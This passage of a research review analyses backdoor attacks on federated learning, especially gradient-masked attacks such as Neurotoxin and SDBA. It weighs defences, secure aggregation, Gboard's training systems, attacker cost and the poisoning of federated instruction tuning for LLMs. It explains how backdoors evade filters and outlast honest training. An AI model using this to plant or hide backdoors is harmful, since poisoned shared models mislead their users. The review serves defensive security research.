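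A mask does not directly limit how strongly a neuron reacts, so MARS might also catch a masked attack. But a backdoor confined to one layer would change only that layer's part of the list, which could make it harder to detect. When Wan and colleagues simulated attackers who deliberately kept the energy low, MARS discarded almost all the honest clients and accepted the malicious ones. Accepting the larger group instead solved this, but it again requires an honest majority.

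Obioma, Sun and Mustafa (2025), in *Defending the Edge*, examine how the models behave instead of how their weights changed. Their server runs each client's model on 64 images and measures how much its internal features vary. They found that backdoored clients' features varied less, presumably because the trigger has to produce the same response every time. Backdoor accuracy averaged about 1.7% in tests with unevenly distributed data, but that average covers many attacks and does not show how well the defence handles a masked one. The defence has the advantage that a mask does not hide the backdoor from a test of the model's behaviour. However, one of its two filters also requires a suspect to resemble another client closely, and a lone attacker may not.

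### The conflict with secure aggregation

All these filters need each client's update or model, but secure aggregation lets the server see only their sum. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that deployed systems did not use detection defences for this reason. FedMAST's server must also recognise the same client from one round to the next. Subramanian and colleagues leave attackers who change their identity to future research.

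Defences that work on the sum of the updates avoid this problem, since the server can still add noise to the sum or keep only its largest entries. But SparseFed, which keeps the largest entries, must first clip each update, and this is difficult when the server cannot measure individual updates. An operator who uses secure aggregation is therefore left with the defences that weakened masked attacks without stopping them.

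Giving up secure aggregation would let the server filter updates but would reduce honest clients' privacy. A possible compromise is to inspect the models inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the server's operator cannot read. Obioma and colleagues suggest this for their defence but did not need it in their implementation. The operator would still learn which clients the filter had rejected, but not what their updates contained.

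### Repairing the model afterwards

Retraining on trusted devices is the simplest repair. Zhang and colleagues write that a few more passes of training erase earlier backdoors, but Neurotoxin is meant to survive them. Retraining on clean data resembles the honest rounds after an attack, so the backdoor lifespans they measured are the closest available guide to how much retraining a masked backdoor needs. Fifty such rounds would not have brought the masked nationality backdoor below the 50% threshold, and the masked base-case backdoor on CIFAR-100 would have needed more than 1,700.

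Larger training steps could erode the backdoor faster, since erosion is proportional to step size in the one-coordinate formula from Sun, Li and colleagues. But large steps may damage the main task, and they have no effect where the honest clients' loss is completely flat. The operator also can't tell when the repair is finished, because measuring backdoor accuracy requires knowing the trigger.

Other repairs try to find the backdoor first. Obioma and colleagues list methods that reconstruct the trigger, prune suspicious neurons and then retrain, or "unlearn" the contributions of suspected clients. They say these methods need clean data, which the operator of a federated system may lack, and that it is hard to remove a backdoor completely without harming the main task. The defences tested in the Neurotoxin and SDBA papers all act during training, so those results do not show how well pruning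 or unlearning works on a masked backdoor.

Masking could make pruning easier or harder. If the mask pushes the backdoor into neurons that ordinary inputs hardly use, an operator could prune those neurons with little loss of accuracy. But Neurotoxin normally masks only 1% to 5% of the coordinates, so much of the backdoor may still share neurons with the main task.

Unlearning requires knowing which updates to remove, but secure aggregation hides this information. By the time anyone notices the attack, many later rounds of training will also have built on the poisoned model.

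If a backdoor is confined to one kind of layer, as in SDBA's attack on GPT-2, an operator who kept a copy of the model from before the attack might be able to remove it by restoring only those layers. As with the transplanted layers in the Layer Smoothing Attack, the older layers might not work well with the newer ones, so the restored model would probably need further training on clean data.

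## How much does this threaten federated systems in use?

If a backdoor outlasts the attack, the attacker needs to control its clients only long enough to plant it. The shared model will still contain the backdoor after a security update clears the malware from the compromised phones or the operator expels the malicious clients.

The backdoor also has to survive until release. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) point out in *Back to the Drawing Board* that the model that makes predictions on a phone is separate from the one in training. Once the operator copies the trained model for release, honest training no longer erodes the backdoor in the copy, so the backdoor keeps working until a newer version replaces that copy.

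How hard these attacks are to carry out depends on who the clients are. In cross-device training, they are thousands to billions of phones, and the server picks a small fraction of them each round. In cross-silo training, they are institutions such as banks or hospitals, usually a hundred at most, and all of them take part in every round.

### How Google trains its keyboard

Gboard, Google's Android keyboard, predicts the next word, so it resembles the Reddit task on which researchers tested masked attacks most thoroughly. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's former method for training Gboard's models and the system that now replaces it.

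In the old system, each selected phone computed its own update, and secure aggregation hid it from the server. In the new one, a phone encrypts its training data and uploads it once. The training program then runs on Google's servers inside sealed trusted execution environments. The table compares both systems with the main Neurotoxin tests on Reddit data.

| | Neurotoxin tests | Gboard, old system | Gboard, new system |
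|---|---|---|---|
| Clients per round | 10 | 6,500 | 6,500 |
| Rounds | Up to 2,200 | 3,000 (Japanese), 8,616 (English) | 3,000 (Japanese), 5,000 (English) |
| One client's weight | 10% | 0.015% | 0.015% |
| Limit on one device | None; attacker in every round of the attack | 8 times in 5,000 rounds (English) | 3 times in 5,000 rounds (English) |
| Noise multiplier | No noise | 7.38 (English) | 5.16 (English) |
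| Gradients computed by | Client | Phone | Server |

The noise multiplier is the standard deviation of the added noise divided by the limit on each client's contribution. Both Gboard systems must therefore clip contributions, but Daly and colleagues do not give the limit.

The last row matters most for masking because phones in the new system never compute gradients, so a compromised phone has none to mask. It can still upload false training data. Daly and colleagues present the change as a gain in privacy and efficiency. It would also rule out Neurotoxin and SDBA as published if the sealed environments stay secure, though Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current ones have known security limitations.

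So far, the new system has trained only models with up to 10 million parameters. On-device training therefore remains relevant for larger models and for other operators. Meta's Papaya system, for example, combined updates in trusted environments but computed the gradients on the phones.

### How many phones would an attacker need?

To match the share of participants that Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker, someone attacking the old Gboard system would have needed 650 malicious phones in every round. With random selection, the attacker would have had to control about 10% of all participating phones, or 850,000 of the 8.5 million that contributed to the Japanese model.

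Zhang and colleagues' weakest attacker poisons only about 0.2% of all updates, but its 40 poisoned updates come in consecutive rounds, and in each of them the attacker has a tenth of the weight. If the attacker instead controlled 0.2% of the 8,000 devices and the server chose ten at random each round, a malicious device would appear about once every 50 rounds. Without a mask, honest training would probably undo most of each poisoned update before the next one arrived. A mask would preserve more of it, but Zhang and colleagues tested no regular gap longer than one round.

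The one-coordinate formula for erosion gives a rough idea of what a small but patient attacker could achieve. Suppose malicious clients make up a share $a$ of every round and honest training removes a fraction $r$ of the accumulated shift each time. The shift then levels off at

$$\frac{a}{r}$$

measured in full-sized malicious updates. With $r = 0.01$, an attacker with a tenth of each round reaches about 3.3 after 40 rounds. One with 0.1% of the phones never gets past 0.1, which the larger attacker adds in its first round. If masking lowered $r$ to 0.001, the smaller attacker's limit would rise to 1, though getting close to it would take a few thousand rounds. Gboard's runs are that long. Masking might therefore help such an attacker build the backdoor in the first place, a benefit that lifespans counted from the attacker's departure do not capture. The nearest test, with 100 clients per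 round, still gave the attacker 65 times as much weight as a single Gboard phone.

Gboard's noise would make this harder, but perhaps not impossible. If 0.1% of the phones were malicious, an average round would include six or seven of them. If they all pushed in the same direction, they could move the sum of the updates by six or seven times the clipping bound, while the noise would typically move it by about seven times the bound along that direction. Over many rounds, the noise would partly cancel out while the attacker's pushes added up.

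Timing would also be an obstacle. The old system completed about 80 to 100 rounds a day. The longest lifespan in the original Neurotoxin tests on the LSTM was 302 rounds, or three to four days at that pace. The English run took 85 days, so a backdoor planted halfway through would probably have faded long before release. This conversion is approximate, because a round with 6,500 phones may erode a backdoor faster or slower than a round with ten.

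In the old system, the server was more likely to pick devices that were often available, or available at unpopular times. An attacker with many phones might have improved its odds of being picked by leaving them plugged in and connected to Wi-Fi around the clock. The new system removes this advantage by using all uploads about equally often.

### The dispute over realistic attackers

Zhang and colleagues write that attackers can easily join by compromising devices. In their example, a company installs altered firmware on its employees' phones so that the keyboard completes a competitor's name with an accusation. *CARVY-FL* (2026), which proposes a defence, lists fake clients as another way to join.

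Shejwalkar and colleagues think such attacks are much harder than the research literature assumes. They estimate that an attacker could realistically compromise at most 0.1% of phones by only tampering with the training data, and at most 0.01% by breaking into the devices and altering their updates. The lower limit applies to gradient masking because it requires altering the updates. Researchers assumed 25% for many earlier attacks, which would mean 250 million phones for an app with a billion installations.

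Their argument is largely about cost. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and break into their operating systems, rent a network of infected phones, or build one by exploiting a popular app. The attacker would then have to avoid malware scanners and Google's checks on devices, and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the training software. Anyone with that much access could make more money by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. An insider who could reach 10% or more of the phones through the app could probably control the server too, and would not need to use clients for a backdoor attack.

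However, the relevant population may be smaller than all users of the app, because Google trains separate models for different languages. During the old Japanese run, 35.5 million phones were available at some point. To control 0.01% of them, an attacker would need 3,550 phones, which would cost about $89,000 at $25 each, before the cost of breaking into them and hiding the attack. Many companies could afford that. But an average round would include fewer than one malicious phone, far fewer than in any of the Neurotoxin experiments.

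Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran experiments on handwritten characters, CIFAR-10 and shopping records, simulating between 1,000 and 34,000 clients and selecting 25 to 50 per round. When the server clipped updates, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on all three datasets, even with 1% of clients malicious. The results without a defence were less reassuring than their summary suggests. Accuracy on the shopping records fell from 85.4% to 76.4% when only 0.01% of clients altered their updates. For the handwritten characters, the paper reports a fall of ten points in one place and about two in another.

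They attribute the robustness without defences to client selection, because many rounds include no malicious client. This would not apply to Gboard. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, at least one appears in about 0.5% of rounds when 50 clients are selected, and in about 48% when 6,500 are selected. Each client has less weight when more are selected, so the attacker's average influence does not increase, but the attacker is present much more often.

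The main objection to applying these experiments to backdoors is that Shejwalkar and colleagues studied untargeted attacks, which try to lower a model's accuracy on all inputs. A backdoor only has to change the model's output when its trigger is present, and a successful one barely affects accuracy on other inputs. The researchers acknowledge this difference in their appendix, where they note that mislabelling data alone can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, but has no effect as an untargeted attack, even on an undefended system.

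Zhang and colleagues overlooked this distinction when they cited the work as evidence that clipping is a strong defence. Their own backdoors survived clipping for hundreds of rounds. The sceptics' estimates of how many phones an attacker can control apply equally to backdoors and other attacks, but their accuracy results do not show that a backdoor would fail with that many phones.

Later research has taken up only part of the criticism. A survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023), called for more practical assumptions and suggested that an attacker with less than 0.1% of the clients could try a single, long-lasting attack. Masking is poorly suited to this because it slows the planting of the backdoor and needs many poisoned updates. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), which proposes a defence, allows for up to half the clients being malicious and calls this a standard assumption.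 Dao and colleagues use 10%. Such tests can show whether a defence withstands heavy attack, but they provide little evidence of how often phones would need it.

### Attacking through the data

Tampering with data needs less access than masking, and it is the route that Gboard's new system leaves open. The system's privacy guarantee offers some protection here. Google limits how much any one device can change the probability of any outcome of training, and measures the limit with a number $\rho$. If $p_k$ is the probability that the finished model has a working backdoor when $k$ malicious devices take part, and $p_0$ is the probability without them, the standard definitions imply

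$$|p_k - p_0| \le k\sqrt{\rho/2}$$

In a live test, the best model from the new system had $\rho = 0.215$. One malicious phone could therefore raise the chance of a backdoor by at most 33 percentage points, two by at most 66, and three by at most 98. The guarantee sets no limit for four or more. These are worst-case limits, and three phones among millions would almost certainly achieve far less.

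An attacker can also poison data without controlling any client. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) tested this on language models in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*. Instruction tuning trains a model on examples of questions or commands with suitable answers, which organisations often collect from public or crowdsourced datasets. Someone who adds poisoned examples to such a dataset can poison the training data of many honest organisations at once.

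Zhao and colleagues simulated ten honest clients that tuned two seven-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Llama 2, on general-knowledge questions for 100 rounds. The trigger was either an ordinary word, "Firstly", or a set of meaningless letter pairs. When poisoned examples made up 10% of the data and were spread over all the clients, backdoor accuracy was between 93% and almost 100%. With 2% poisoned, it still exceeded 70%.

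The backdoor depended on reaching many clients. At a poison ratio of 10%, backdoor accuracy stayed below 1% when one client in ten had poisoned data, but exceeded 60% when four in ten did. Two defences, Krum and a filter called FreqFed, kept backdoor accuracy close to zero as long as fewer than half the clients had poisoned data, and failed only beyond that. These results are more mixed than Zhao and colleagues suggest when they conclude that existing defences are fundamentally ineffective against this threat.

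The experiment did not measure how long the backdoor lasts. The clients kept their poisoned data until training ended, so there was no later period in which honest training could weaken the backdoor. The experiment also did not use gradient masking, since every client followed the normal procedure. This kind of attacker may not need a durable backdoor. The attacker can leave after publishing the poisoned data, and honest clients will renew the backdoor every time they train on it.

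### Training among a few institutions

An institution in a federation has far more influence than a phone. In a federation of four, each member has about a quarter of the weight and takes part in every round, so a single compromised member exceeds the one-in-ten share in most masking experiments.

Some recent federations have only three or four members. In *From Pilots to Production*, Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues (2026) describe a system that links three US nuclear-security laboratories, Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos. After trials on public scientific papers, the laboratories used it to train models on proprietary data. In another project, four supercomputing sites tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on chemistry tasks in only eight rounds.

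A backdoor's ability to last hundreds of rounds matters little in a run of only eight. If one of the four sites were compromised only in the sixth round, its backdoor would have to survive two more rounds, with a total of eight honest updates. It might do so even without gradient masking. But an institution can do much more training per round than a phone, so each round could also erode more of the backdoor.

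Small federations also have fewer defences to choose from. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe Multi-Krum as needing more than $2m + 2$ updates to deal with $m$ malicious ones. Defending against one malicious client therefore takes at least five participants, so a federation of four cannot use the method.

Attackers should find it much harder to get into a federation of institutions, though. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider altered updates an impractical threat there, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their computers, so an attacker would have to hack a member or persuade one to break its contract. They also argue that altering updates requires long-term access to the victim's systems, whereas ordinary data breaches are short and only steal information. Durable backdoors weaken this argument, because an attacker who can alter the training software briefly may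 not need long-term access.

Kotevska and colleagues describe technical controls on who may connect, what may leave each site and where the code may run. They also discuss how a site can decide whether to trust training software that someone else wrote, and recommend that independent reviewers sign it. This trust also matters for backdoors, because if several members ran the same compromised software, the attacker would control all their updates without breaking into each one separately.

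For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 practitioners and researchers, 11 of them from projects in production. The interviewees mostly relied on legal contracts and a central coordinator to establish trust between members. The study also found that few organisations have adopted cross-silo federated learning, which limits how many systems are exposed today.

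### A test on surveillance video

STAIN-FL, which Kaur and colleagues presented in August 2026, is the most direct test of a masked attack in an institutional setting. Four simulated agencies jointly train a model to detect crimes and accidents in surveillance footage. One compromised agency relabels its own low-light videos of these incidents as normal. The attacker wants every agency's system to miss incidents in the dark. Because darkness is the trigger, nobody has to tamper with the cameras.

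The data came from 1,900 real surveillance videos, half of which showed an incident. Training lasted 1,000 rounds, and the attack began in round 50. Kaur and colleagues ran each of 20 configurations five times, so their averages are more reliable than results from single runs.

When the compromised agency attacked only occasionally, backdoor accuracy peaked at an average of 56.7% under FedAvg and 54.2% under FedProx, a variant that discourages clients from moving far from the shared model. Kaur and colleagues emphasise that backdoor accuracy was above 25% for an average of 336 rounds after these attacks under FedAvg.

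That figure is a total of rounds that need not be consecutive. By another measure in the same paper, backdoor accuracy took 120 rounds on average to fall below 25% and stay there. The two figures are consistent only if the second measure smooths out short fluctuations. Backdoor accuracy was above 50%, the threshold common in other studies, for only two or three rounds after the attack.

A threshold of 25% is also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how many dark incidents an unattacked model would miss. Suppose, as an invented case, that a clean model missed 23% of them on average, with a standard deviation of six percentage points across rounds, about what Kaur and colleagues measured after the attacks. Its miss rate would exceed 25% in roughly 340 of 919 rounds, the length of the period they observed after one of the attacks. It would exceed 30% in about 110, compared with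 the 137 they measured on average. The long tail could therefore be ordinary error, or it could equally be a weak backdoor that never quite disappeared, as Kaur and colleagues believe. A run without an attack would help distinguish between these explanations.

The experiment also cannot show that masking made the backdoors last, because every attack used a mask. It does show that one compromised member of a small federation can briefly make a shared detector miss more than half of the incidents it targets.

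### Real incidents

Every masked backdoor described so far was planted by researchers in a simulation, so the evidence for a threat comes from experiments rather than a documented attack on a deployed system. Daly and colleagues report no attack on Gboard, but their paper is about privacy and efficiency, and they did not set out to look for backdoors.

A successful attack could also go unnoticed. It would barely change accuracy on the main task, and secure aggregation would hide the attacker's updates. A user who saw an offensive keyboard suggestion could not easily tell whether an attacker had planted it or the model had learned it from other people's typing.
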